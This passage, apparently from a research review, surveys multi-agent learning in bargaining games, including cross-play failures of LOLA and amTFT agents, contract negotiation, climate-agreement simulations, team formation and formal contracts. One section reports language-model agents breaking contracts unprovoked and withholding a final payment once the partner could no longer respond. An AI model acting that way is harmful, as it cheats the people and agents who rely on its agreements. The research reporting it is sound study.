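| amTFT, both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents lost half of their joint payoff when they met partners from other runs, although every run used the same program. These agents could remember only the previous round, and most pairs learned to always choose Bach, always choose Stravinsky, or alternate between them. The designers hadn't specified which of these they should learn. With amTFT, performance across runs depended on the welfare function the designer chose for each agent. Two agents with the same welfare function did nearly as well across runs as within one, while two agents with different functions got nothing, regardless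 of which player had which function.

Cross-play can also fail because a new partner puts an agent in situations it never met in training. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), pairs of agents cook together for a shared reward. In some kitchen layouts, most ordinary agents did badly with partners from other runs, but agents that had trained from a wider range of starting situations worked well with all of them. Inexperience might also explain why the amTFT agents never recovered from a mismatch, since a successful pair rarely encounters one. But wider training would still have to teach one of the two agents to give way, and the rules of Bach or Stravinsky don't determine which one.

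Other experimental choices also matter. Stastny and colleagues tuned their methods for good results in self-play, and discarded amTFT runs that were meant to maximise the total but learned the equal outcome. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs ended near the equal outcome, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the largest total as "utilitarian". Pairing these with the other LOLA runs caused little extra failure, so most of the evidence from that game comes from amTFT.

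### What the choice of methods implies

Unlike naive independent learners, LOLA and amTFT are designed to bring about cooperation, and both do so in the prisoner's dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, no player can profit from a mismatch. Greed alone therefore cannot explain the failures, and making agents more cooperative does not prevent them unless the agents also cooperate in compatible ways.

The experiments do not measure how ordinary independent learners would do, but a calculation suggests they would have the same trouble. Suppose two gradual learners like those in the 40/60 game start with random probabilities of choosing Bach. About 55% of pairs end up always choosing Bach, and the rest always choose Stravinsky. If agents from different runs meet, they mismatch about half the time, and the average joint payoff falls from 4.5 to 2.3.

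### Mistaking a fairness rule for cheating

An amTFT agent looks for cheating by checking whether its partner has gained by leaving the cooperative plan. In Bach or Stravinsky, a partner that keeps choosing the other concert gains nothing, so the agent doesn't count it as a cheat. The agent has no other way to respond, and the mismatch continues.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, the same check can set off a conflict. Suppose one agent follows the inequity-averse rule and takes a Disagreement coin to make up for earning less from the Cooperation coins. Its partner maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and under that rule both players take only Cooperation coins. The partner therefore counts the extra coin as a gain from cheating and punishes the agent. Stastny and colleagues observed amTFT agents punishing partners whose actions served an impartial welfare function.

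When one player maximised the sum and the other was averse to inequity, the pair scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which rule. A plausible explanation is that only the player that earns less from Cooperation coins has a reason to take extra ones. If that player maximises the sum, it doesn't take them, so it doesn't matter whether its partner would tolerate this.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that mutual punishment can last forever. In their example, each agent follows its own plan until the partner departs from it once, and from then on takes the action that most limits the partner's payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 punishes by choosing Bach, which holds player 2 to at most 1 point, and player 2 punishes by choosing Stravinsky. If each agent learned the deal that favours the other player, player 1 opens with Stravinsky and player 2 opens with Bach. Each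 treats the other's choice as a breach, so player 1 switches to Bach just as player 2 switches to Stravinsky. They then mismatch in every later round and both get nothing, even though each had been ready to accept the other's favourite deal.

### Switching between several rules

To avoid such conflicts, Stastny and colleagues gave the amTFT agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent draws again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that a different idea of fairness cannot explain.

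The random draw helps when both agents are flexible. If each always switched to the other's last rule, they could swap rules forever, like the two agents in the door game that keep changing sides. If each instead draws from the same two rules with equal probability, they match half the time and need two draws on average to agree.

In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no rule in common. The results for the asymmetric Coin Game are below, with one role's rules in the rows and the other's in the columns.

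| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both rules** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the pairing that scored 0.12, adding the second rule to either agent's set removed most of the loss. However, the method requires the designer to list the possible rules in advance, and the agent needs to know its partner's rewards to recognise which rule the partner is following. The method also cannot settle disagreements about facts, such as how likely a project is to succeed.

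### The cost of flexibility

A flexible agent ends up following the rule of an inflexible partner. The working paper shows the resulting incentive with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Before playing, each agent announces which rules it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents draw a rule at random from the overlap, and otherwise each follows its own default. For player 1 the default is the sum, and for player 2 it is the inequity-averse rule. These are the payoffs if each agent either accepts both rules or insists on the one that favours it:

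| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This has the same structure as the 40/60 game. If its partner is flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2. If both insist, both get nothing. Insisting is the better choice for either player as long as the partner insists less than a third of the time, which is the same threshold as for demanding 60. The agents' conflict has moved from which concert to attend to which rule to accept.

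The problem disappears if the players don't care which option they choose. In the door game, an agent loses nothing by announcing that it accepts either door, but in bargaining, the agent that gives way gets a worse deal.

Better training cannot remove this trade-off, because an agent that yields gives its partner a reason to hold out. Suppose player 1 comes from a pair in equilibrium at Bach and player 2 from a pair in equilibrium at Stravinsky. Player 2's original partner earned 2 points and could not have earned more by changing its policy, so player 1 can't earn more than 2 either. By the same argument, player 2 can earn at most 1, which is what player 1's original partner earned. Player 1 would have to yield for them to reach the equal deal of (2, 2). But then player 1's original partner could also have earned 2 by insisting on Stravinsky, so that pair would not have been in equilibrium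 at Bach. Stastny and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that a policy robust to partners with different rules becomes exploitable.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) shows learners losing out in this way. In a game with the same structure, one type of agent had no reason to change its behaviour when it received no reward. It won its preferred outcome against every learning agent because the learners adapted to it. Tests of flexibility can miss this weakness. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes scenarios in which every partner always plays Bach, or every partner always plays Stravinsky. An agent does well in these scenarios by conforming, so one that gave way to anyone would pass.

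An agent can be more selective and give way only to partners that cannot adapt. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), an agent keeps signalling the more valuable convention when it detects that its partner can adapt. It did better than other methods with adaptive partners and about as well with fixed ones. The tasks were cooperative, so both agents wanted the same convention. In bargaining, two such agents might each recognise the other as adaptable and hold out for different deals.

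### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer negotiation experiments don't directly test the result, because they don't pair negotiators from separate training runs in a game where reasonable fairness rules conflict. Several use games in which such a conflict is unlikely.

When a buyer and seller know each other's price limits, every price between those limits gives the same total gain, and both the Nash product and the worst-off rule select the midpoint. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave five language models this information and had each bargain with a copy of itself. For every model, the average price differed from the midpoint by at most 7% of the surplus, and at least 98.8% of negotiations ended in a deal. If models from different makers also lean towards an equal split, they share a convention without having trained together. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found no cross-play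 gap for two large models used as reference sellers. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 against a buyer using the same model and 0.513 against one using Terra, while Terra scored 0.503 against its own model and 0.504 against Claude Sonnet 5.

Other experiments train only one side. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a trained buyer negotiated with GPT-5.4, a seller it had not encountered in training, and reached a deal 75.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the untrained buyer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once and reported that its strategies also worked with unfamiliar styles of buyer. These results suggest that bargaining skill can transfer to new partners, but they don't show what happens when two agents have each learned to hold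 out for a different deal.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, matched ten training runs of each method against ten of another in a simplified version of Cao and colleagues' division game. Agents trained with their partner-aware method cooperated with each other. But in that game each item is worth 5 points to one agent and 1 to the other, and the best plan is for each agent to take what it values more. With one item of each kind, both agents get 5 points under this plan and 3 if both claim everything. Because the two agents gain equally, the same plan is best whether plans are ranked by the sum of the agents' points, the product, or the points of the worse-off agent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models but only pairs trained agents that share a seed number, so its results cannot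 show whether different runs of one method learn compatible habits.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by having different language models play a version of Bach or Stravinsky with each other. In 11 of 12 pairings, the models mostly or always chose the outcome that favours seat A, whichever model sat there, even though the model in seat B knew that the other outcome would pay it more. Seat A's favourite was also listed first, so the models may share a preference for the first option. That would prevent a mismatch, but seat B would keep getting the worse deal, and reordering the options might change who benefits.

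## Why is it harder when the deal is carried out in a later stage?

In most of the games so far, accepting a deal settles what each agent gets. When an agent in Cao and colleagues' division game accepts a proposal, the program hands out the peppers and cherries and the episode ends. Other agreements are promises about future actions, such as a weekly delivery or a cut in emissions. The value of these deals depends on what the agents do afterwards, so agents have to learn both which deals to accept and how to behave once they have accepted one.

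### The two-stage game

Sajja and colleagues model contracting as a negotiation stage followed by an action stage, which they call performance. Each player starts with private information, such as a supplier's costs. In the negotiation stage, the players exchange messages, and after each message the protocol determines whether they continue, walk away or have a contract. They enter the action stage if they have a contract; otherwise the game ends. In the action stage, each player acts on what it has observed and may follow or ignore the contract. The players' payoffs depend on what happens in this stage.

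A contract divides ways of behaving into those that comply and those that don't. Let τ stand for everything that happens in the action stage, and let C(τ) be 1 if those events satisfy the contract and 0 otherwise. The players' policies comply if

P(C(τ) = 1) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is an allowance for accidents, set at 5% in the experiments. The value of a contract to a player is the payoff it can expect if both players comply for as long as the other does. Sajja and colleagues can calculate this value because they know the rules and probabilities of their simulation. A learning agent has to estimate it from the payoffs that followed earlier contracts, including the ones that somebody broke.

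Language models negotiated well as long as the action stage was predictable. Sajja and colleagues paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in all nine combinations. When prices were fixed and nothing spoiled or went missing, some of the contracts were Pareto-optimal. In the two most uncertain versions, only three of the nine pairings in one and seven in the other reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with an ambitious target and lowered it as the deadline approached did better, although it never learned its partner's private information.

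The suppliers had to anticipate prices, spoilage and lost deliveries, and 11% to 31% of their proposals were infeasible, compared with at most 3.5% of the customers'. The models didn't include clauses for mishaps, such as moving a missed delivery to the following week, unless the researchers prompted them to. Adding these clauses hardly made the contracts easier to keep.

In the eleven-week action stage, the customer pays in odd weeks and the supplier delivers in even weeks, so the last payment falls due after the last delivery, when the supplier can no longer respond. GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually withheld that payment, averaged 366 points as a customer, compared with 344 for the contract-keeping program in the same role. Suppliers also broke contracts without provocation. Claude Opus 5 did so in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. In one game, a Claude supplier stopped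 delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients.

These breaches remained about as common when a compliant pair's chance of satisfying the contract rose from 55% to 95%, so strict terms do not explain them. Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with each other again, reduced unprovoked breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. With both additions, the models earned much less as suppliers than the contract-keeping program did. The models were following instructions to maximise their own payoff, so these tests show how tempting a breach is, but not what agents would learn from repeated rewards.

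### What a promise is worth

A small game shows what such agents would have to learn. Two agents can make a deal and then each decide whether to comply. An agent that complies loses 1 point, and its partner gains 4. If they make no deal, both get 0.

| | Partner complies | Partner breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Agent breaks the deal** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the partner complies with probability q, an agent that complies itself averages

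3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1.

An agent gains from the deal on average only if q, the probability that its partner complies, is above one in four. Each side gets 3 points if both comply, but the agent's expected gain ranges from −1 to 3, depending on q. In the negotiation stage, the agent has to judge whether q is high enough, and q keeps changing during training.

### Rewards that arrive after the negotiation

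Making or accepting an offer earns no reward in itself. The reward comes at the end of an action stage that may involve dozens of further moves, all of which affect the reward. Working out how much each earlier move contributed to it is the problem of *credit assignment*.

Suppose making a deal adds 1 point on average to an agent's total for the episode, while everything else in the action stage makes that total vary with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent compares n episodes with a deal to n episodes without one, its estimate of the difference has a standard error of 10 × √(2/n). The agent needs 800 episodes of each kind before the true difference is twice the standard error. If the standard deviation were only 1, it would need 8 of each.

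Many programs reduce this noise with a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the reward still to come. If the critic predicts more reward after a deal than after a refusal, the agent can credit the acceptance without waiting for the episode to end. But the critic learns from past action stages, so its predictions reflect how well the agents carried out their deals then.

### Why early deals go badly

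At the start of training, agents are bad at carrying out deals even when they try to. Suppose each agent always gives up 1 point to comply but succeeds in delivering the 4 points only with probability s. A deal is then worth 4s − 1 points to each of them on average. At s = 0.1 they lose 0.6 points per deal, and at s = 0.9 they would gain 2.6. An agent that judges deals by its early experience learns to refuse them. If each agent agrees only 10% of the time, one episode in a hundred contains a deal, so they get little practice in the skills that would make deals worthwhile. Similarly, proposers in the ultimatum game stopped making the small offers that responders needed to learn from.

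Skilled agents can still learn to break their deals. If an agent's partner complies with probability q, breaking the deal earns the agent 4q on average, 1 point more than complying would. A gradual learner therefore moves towards breaking deals, whatever its partner does. If the agent itself complies with probability p, a deal is worth 4q − p to it. Two agents that each comply half the time therefore gain 1.5 points each per deal. When both comply 10% of the time, they gain 0.3, and when neither complies, they gain nothing. Accepting and refusing a deal then earn the same, so the agents can no longer learn from the negotiation stage which to choose.

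One agent may learn to break deals before the other does. Suppose the slower learner still complies half the time while its partner never does. The slower learner loses half a point per deal, so it starts to refuse deals, and its partner no longer gains 2 points from each one. But the refusals come in later episodes, and an independent learner credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. The partner's update therefore never counts the lost deals as a consequence of breaking earlier ones. Opponent shaping is meant to take such consequences into account.

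### Promises that nothing enforces

An agent that intends to break a deal never loses by making one, because it gets 4 points if its partner complies and 0 if not. Loyal and disloyal agents both have reason to promise compliance, so a promise alone does not distinguish them. In this respect, a non-binding agreement is a form of cheap talk.

Repetition can give agents a reason to comply with a deal. Suppose both agents comply until one of them breaks a deal, after which they make no more deals. If each round leads to another with probability δ, complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average, and breaking the deal now is worth 4. Complying is better if δ is above 1/4. Repetition doesn't help if both agents know which round is the last. In that round, breaking the deal can't lose them any future deals, so they both break it. Complying in the round before then can't protect a later deal, so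 they break that one too, and so on back to the first round.

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys negotiation experiments with Colored Trails, a board game in which two or more players trade resources they need to reach their goals. In one version, two players agree on an exchange and then simultaneously choose what to send. They can send less than they promised, or nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody keeps an agreement. A computer player that followed this equilibrium strategy with people usually failed to reach its goal. Another program used data about people to predict which offers they would accept and how far they would keep their agreements, and it outperformed people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. That program could learn from a human population with stable habits, but two agents that train together can learn only from each other's changing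 behaviour.

### Four countries and a climate agreement

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) tested independent learners in a game with all of these difficulties. Four identical countries set their climate policy every year from 2016 to 2085. Each chooses an effort of 0, 0.5 or 1 on three kinds of mitigation (cleaner energy, less methane and better land use) and invests 0%, 3% or 8% of its output in protection against climate damage. Mitigation costs a country the square of its effort, but all four countries benefit from less warming.

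A year consists of three steps:

1. **Proposal.** Each country sends each of the others a promise and a request, both of them levels of effort on methane.
2. **Evaluation.** Each country accepts or rejects the proposals it has received.
3. **Climate.** Each country chooses its actual policy, the simulated climate moves forward a year, and each receives its reward.

The reward is minus the sum of climate damage and policy costs, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. Countries receive no reward during the proposal and evaluation steps. Damage grows with the fourth power of warming, and the last year's reward also includes the damage expected over the following 15 years. If a country accepts several commitments, the most demanding one applies.

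Each country has its own network with a memory and a critic. The network trains only on that country's reward, using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues trained the four countries three times in each condition and reported the range of results.

The first experiment used non-binding agreements, so breaking one had no direct consequence. The benchmark was a fixed *equal-effort* policy, in which all countries make the same effort every year. At a medium level of climate damage, this policy gave a collective reward of −87.12, while the trained countries did worse, with −89.50 to −88.15. They also shared the work unevenly, with individual countries doing between 13% and 46% of all mitigation. Even the best-off country in the three runs scored −21.94, less than the −21.78 each would have received under equal effort.

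In a further calculation, one country reduces its mitigation while the other three continue as before. Its reward rises from −21.78 to −21.69, the others' rewards each fall to −21.87, and the collective reward drops to −87.32. Equal effort is therefore unstable, because a country that learns only from its own reward always has an incentive to do a little less, just as each agent in the small game gains 1 point by breaking the deal.

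The trained countries fell 8% to 10% short of the equal-effort benchmark when climate damage was high, compared with 1% to 3% when it was medium. Because the experiment has no condition without negotiation, it cannot show whether non-binding agreements helped a little, made no difference or did harm.

### Penalties for breaking a commitment

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues then gave a country a fixed penalty for each year in which its methane effort fell below its commitment. They tested three sizes of penalty at medium climate damage. In the table, the collective reward excludes the penalties, and accepted effort is the average effort level in the commitments a country accepted.

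| Penalty | Collective reward | Broken commitments | Accepted effort | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | – | – | 1.54–1.56 |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 5–15 of 69 | 0.11–0.68 | 1.47–1.48 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 0 | 0.19–0.83 | 1.47 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 0 | 0.00–0.32 | 1.47–1.48 |

Even a low penalty raised the collective reward above the equal-effort benchmark, so that benchmark is not the best the countries could do. A medium penalty eliminated violations and left the reward about the same. Under a high penalty, the countries still broke no commitments, but they accepted much less ambitious ones. The highest average effort that any country accepted fell from 0.83 to 0.32, and at least one country accepted no proposals.

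The small game suggests why a penalty can be too high for learners even if it would suit experienced agents. If breaking a deal costs c points, an agent that breaks it averages 4q − c, so complying is better whenever c is above 1. But two beginners that comply at random half the time each average

4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × c = 1.5 − 0.5c

per deal, which is negative if c is above 3. With a penalty of 2, they gain from deals from the start and also have a reason to become more reliable. With a penalty of 10, they lose 3.5 points per deal and may learn to refuse deals before they learn to keep them. The climate game offers another way to avoid a penalty, which is to accept only commitments that are easy to meet. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues did not test when in training the countries became cautious, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

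Penalties also make credit assignment easier. A methane commitment affects warming over decades, but the penalty for breaking it comes in the same year, two steps after the proposal. The experiment does not separate the effect of easier credit assignment from that of deterrence.

Although ambition dropped under the high penalty, peak warming was about the same as under the medium penalty, so the countries reduced emissions without promising to do so. The lower reward probably came from costlier or badly timed policies, or from less protection against damage. A single poor run may also explain most of it, since the best of the three runs scored −85.71, close to the results with smaller penalties.

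Moll-Elsborg and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so they cannot say how often each outcome would occur. The countries are identical, so they have no dispute over whether a richer country should do more. Each agreement is between two countries and covers only methane, and the penalties come from an outside authority, which real climate agreements usually lack. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept that supports conclusions about mechanisms, not predictions about countries. The evidence that some penalty helps is fairly clear, because every run with a low or medium penalty beat every run without one, but there is weaker evidence that a high penalty hurts.

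### Agreements that restrict later actions

A designer can also rule out breaches. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) does this in RICE-N, a simulation of the world economy and climate that inspired the four-country game. Each five-year time step starts with a negotiation. An accepted proposal sets a minimum mitigation rate for a region. The region then chooses its savings, trade and mitigation within that limit, so it can't break the deal even if it regrets it.

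Zhang and colleagues compared two negotiation protocols with a baseline without negotiation. In the first, regions make bilateral proposals. In the second, called Basic Club, regions that accept a proposed rate form a club with a common minimum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that regions outside the club face a tariff proportional to how far they fall short of that minimum. Both protocols substantially reduced warming and distributed the costs more equally, with a small loss of production.

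These results show that enforceable agreements can change the outcome, but it is less clear whether the regions learned to bargain. In *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI*, Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023) trained agents from scratch on an earlier version of RICE-N with 27 regions, five times with the default negotiation protocol and five times without negotiation. Negotiation reduced warming from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees but lowered the collective reward from 165.5 to 152.9. No region gained, and the worst-hit lost about a quarter of its reward. Marjou and colleagues could not explain why agents that maximise their own reward would accept these losses. Exports also fell almost to zero with negotiation, for unknown reasons, so mitigation may not account for the entire loss.

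The agents may not have learned which proposals to refuse. According to *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* (2023), an entry in a competition to design better protocols for RICE-N, every region ended training with the same minimum mitigation rate of 90%. Agents that respond at random could produce something similar. Suppose a region has to follow the strictest proposal it accepts, as in the four-country game, and accepts half of all proposals at random. If 26 partners each propose a rate at random from ten levels between 0% and 90%, the region has about a 74% chance of accepting at least one proposal of 90%, and about a 94% chance of ending up with a minimum of at least 80%. Researchers could check whether this explains the result by comparing the trained regions with untrained ones under the same protocol.

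### Five agents that form teams

Better evidence that independent learners can reach agreement comes from a game where deals are binding and pay out immediately. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) gave each of five agents a weight representing its resources. A team succeeds if its combined weight reaches 15. Its members then divide a fixed reward, and agents outside the team get nothing. The agents still have an incentive to over-claim and still face partners that change, but they don't have to learn how to carry out a deal or worry that someone will break it.

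In the *Propose-Accept* version, the program picks an agent at random to propose a team and a division of the reward. If all the proposed members accept, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the game either continues with a new random proposer or ends with no reward for anyone. Each agent trained for 500,000 games on its own reward. The weights varied from game to game, and Bachrach and colleagues tested the agents on weights they had not seen.

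The agents each averaged about 20% of the available reward, which is what five agents would average if they always agreed, so nearly all their games must have ended in a deal. They also bargained better than simple programs. When Bachrach and colleagues replaced one of the five with a program that bargained for a share in proportion to its weight, the program averaged 17.8%. A program that used the fair shares from cooperative game theory averaged 18.5%. In both cases the four learning agents had trained alongside the program, so the comparison does not show how they would bargain with one they had not trained with.

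### Comparing the deals with fair shares

Bachrach and colleagues used the *Shapley value* as their standard of fairness. If agents join a team one by one, the agent whose arrival first makes the team heavy enough is *pivotal*. An agent's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. For example, if three political parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and need 50 to govern, the second party to join is always pivotal. Each party is second in one third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even the party with 2 seats.

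Bachrach and colleagues illustrate their game with agents of weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Any three of them can form a successful team, but only some pairs can. Counting the orders gives these shares:

| Weight | Partners it can form a pair with | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 9 | 17.1% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 8, 9 | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 7, 9 | 22.9% | 23.3% |
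| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | 25.7% | 31.7% |

The agents with weights 7 and 8 have the same Shapley value because the extra unit of weight gives the heavier one no additional options. The lightest agent is in a weak position because it cannot succeed with only one partner.

For most sets of weights, the trained agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values, although nobody had trained them to be fair. Competition between possible teams may explain this. An agent that demands too much risks being left out, while one that accepts too little gives up better offers from other teams. A two-agent game lacks this competition because neither agent can turn to anyone else.

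The agents' shares matched the Shapley values less closely when some agents had a much stronger position than others. Strong agents still received more than weak ones, but the division was more equal than the Shapley values. The match improved when Bachrach and colleagues used weights that varied less. This is a fairly easy test, because the Shapley values are then mostly close to 20%, and agents that shared equally over many games would also match them well.

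### How position changes the split

The same team game has a spatial version, *Team Patches*, which the agents play on a 15 by 15 grid. An agent joins a team by walking onto a coloured patch, where it sets the minimum share it will accept. The game ends when the agents on one patch have enough combined weight and their demands don't exceed the reward. If that doesn't happen within 100 steps, everyone gets nothing. Here too, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values, even though they had to coordinate their movements as well as their demands.

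Bachrach and colleagues then varied the heaviest agent's starting position from right beside a patch to ten squares away, while the others always started fairly close to one. The heaviest agent's share fell sharply as its distance increased, because the lighter agents had more time to form a team before it arrived. The Shapley value does not capture this effect, because it depends only on which teams can succeed, not on how quickly they can form.

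### Testing the network and the learning

The remaining gap between the agents' rewards and their Shapley values could have arisen because the agents' networks were too small to work out each agent's strength. To test this, Bachrach and colleagues trained a separate, smaller network to predict Shapley values from sets of weights. They gave it the correct values for 80% of 3,000 sets, and it predicted the values for the rest well. Limited capacity therefore seems an unlikely explanation.

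The agents had a harder task because they had to learn their bargaining strength from rewards alone. Bachrach and colleagues therefore trained another group that could see everyone's Shapley values throughout the game. This group's deals deviated in the same way, so misjudged bargaining strength did not cause the gap. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning itself caused it, because either the agents failed to find strong strategies for the protocol or their partners' changing behaviour led them to a different outcome.

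The test does not show that better learning would close the gap, because the agents were maximising their own rewards and the rules of the negotiation also affect how much such agents can get. Bachrach and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for a simplified version with a fixed number of rounds by working backwards from the last one. In that round, as in the ultimatum game, any agent accepts a single unit of reward, so the proposer picks the successful team that requires giving away the least and keeps the rest. The equilibrium payoffs were correlated with the Shapley values but not identical to them, so even agents that learned perfectly could end up with a division that differs from the Shapley values.

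## Do binding contracts or partner-aware learning bring agreement?

The agents that formed teams had an advantage over the four countries in the climate game because the rules of their game enforced every deal. *Formal contracts* extend this enforcement to promises about later actions by changing the reward for each action. Opponent shaping keeps the rewards the same but changes the learner so that it accounts for how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. Contracts therefore address the incentive to claim too much or break a deal, while opponent shaping addresses the non-stationarity that an independent learner cannot represent.

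### How a contract changes the payoffs

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates formal contracts with a prisoner's dilemma. Under the contract, an agent that defects transfers 1.5 points to the other agent. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| Actions | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only the first cooperates | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
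| Only the second cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, defecting earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. With the contract, cooperating earns 0.5 points more, again whatever the partner does. Two independent learners should therefore learn to cooperate under the contract, even while both are changing their behavior.

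The agents have to adopt the contract themselves. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets the payments between agents for each situation and combination of actions, and may add a payment on signing. The payments only move reward from one agent to another. If all the other agents accept, they play with the changed rewards. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. An agent can still take any action under a contract, but the program makes the payments automatically, so it cannot withhold a payment it owes, unlike the language models that Sajja and colleagues tested. The penalties for broken climate commitments worked similarly, except that the researchers chose the size of the penalties.

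Weaker arrangements don't have the same effect. Under *gifting*, an agent may give some of its reward to another agent at any time, but a selfish agent has no reason to do so once it has received the help it wanted. Agents could also commit to actions without payment. But in the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing, so no selfish agent would commit to cleaning while the others eat.

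### The efficiency theorem

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with enough contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the largest total reward they could achieve together. The proof relies on four main assumptions:

- Every agent observes the full state of the game.
- Payments can depend on the state and on everyone's actions.
- Payments can be as large as R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward in a single step and γ is the discount factor. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100 points.
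- Only one agent makes proposals.

The contracts can be simpler if the next state always reveals whether an agent has departed from the plan, and which agent. Payments then need to depend only on the current and next states.

To see why the theorem holds, let W be the largest total reward, and let D be the total the other agents would get if they refused. No agent accepts a contract that leaves it worse off than refusing, so the proposer can get at most W − D. It can reach this maximum with a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan more than it could gain by departing, and charges each of the other agents a signing fee equal to that agent's benefit from the deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, W is −2 and D is also −2, because the partner gets −2 if it refuses, so the proposer can get 0. The contract in the table gives each agent −1, and a signing fee of 1 point transfers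 the partner's whole benefit to the proposer.

The partner now gets −2 whether it accepts or refuses, but in equilibrium it must accept the full fee. If it refused, the proposer could lower the fee slightly, and the partner would strictly prefer to accept. However small that reduction, a smaller one would earn the proposer more, so the proposer would have no best offer, which an equilibrium requires. A wasteful contract cannot be an equilibrium either, because it would leave the proposer with less than W − D.

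### Bargaining over the contract

In this equilibrium the proposer keeps the entire surplus, as in the ultimatum game. The theorem guarantees only the total, not how it is divided, so learning agents may end up with a more even split, as in the ultimatum game when responders learn slowly.

A contract can also prevent breakdowns in the 40/60 game. Suppose the agents would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium and average 40 points each. Agent A proposes that B pay it 30 points whenever B demands 60. B then earns more by demanding 40, whatever A does, so A can safely demand 60. A gets 60 points, and B gets the 40 it would have averaged without the contract. The agents avoid a clash because the rules let only A write the contract. If both could write one, each would want the version that gives it 60, and the original dispute would return.

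Christoffersen and colleagues show that a second proposer can also make the outcome wasteful. In their example, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one agent keeps the right to propose only while the first player cooperates and the second defects. The pair then loses 3 points a round, compared with 2 if both cooperated. The agent still proposes a contract that enforces the wasteful outcome, because it would otherwise lose its bargaining power to its partner.

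The theorem also assumes full information, so it doesn't conflict with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result for private values. A proposer that doesn't know how much its partner would get by refusing may set a fee the partner won't pay.

A designer could limit the payments to protect the other agents, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that this may reduce the total reward. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) addresses the same problem when a separate party, the principal, writes the contracts. The principal offers every agent the same linear contract to make the outcome fairer while maintaining the total reward.

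### Learning to propose and accept contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learners can find good contracts in five games. They fixed the form of the contract for each game, and the proposer chose only the size of the payment.

| Game | Conflict | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the others |
| Public goods | Investments grow by 20%, but everyone shares the proceeds equally | Agents pay for what they don't invest |
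| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few are left | Agents pay for eating apples in sparse areas |
| Cleanup | Cleaning the river earns nothing | The others pay for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Cars hold up an ambulance behind them | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it |

They trained groups of two, four and eight agents with PPO, five times in each condition. For comparison, they trained agents separately on their own rewards, with and without gifting. In a fourth condition, *joint training*, a single learner chose every agent's actions to maximise their total reward.

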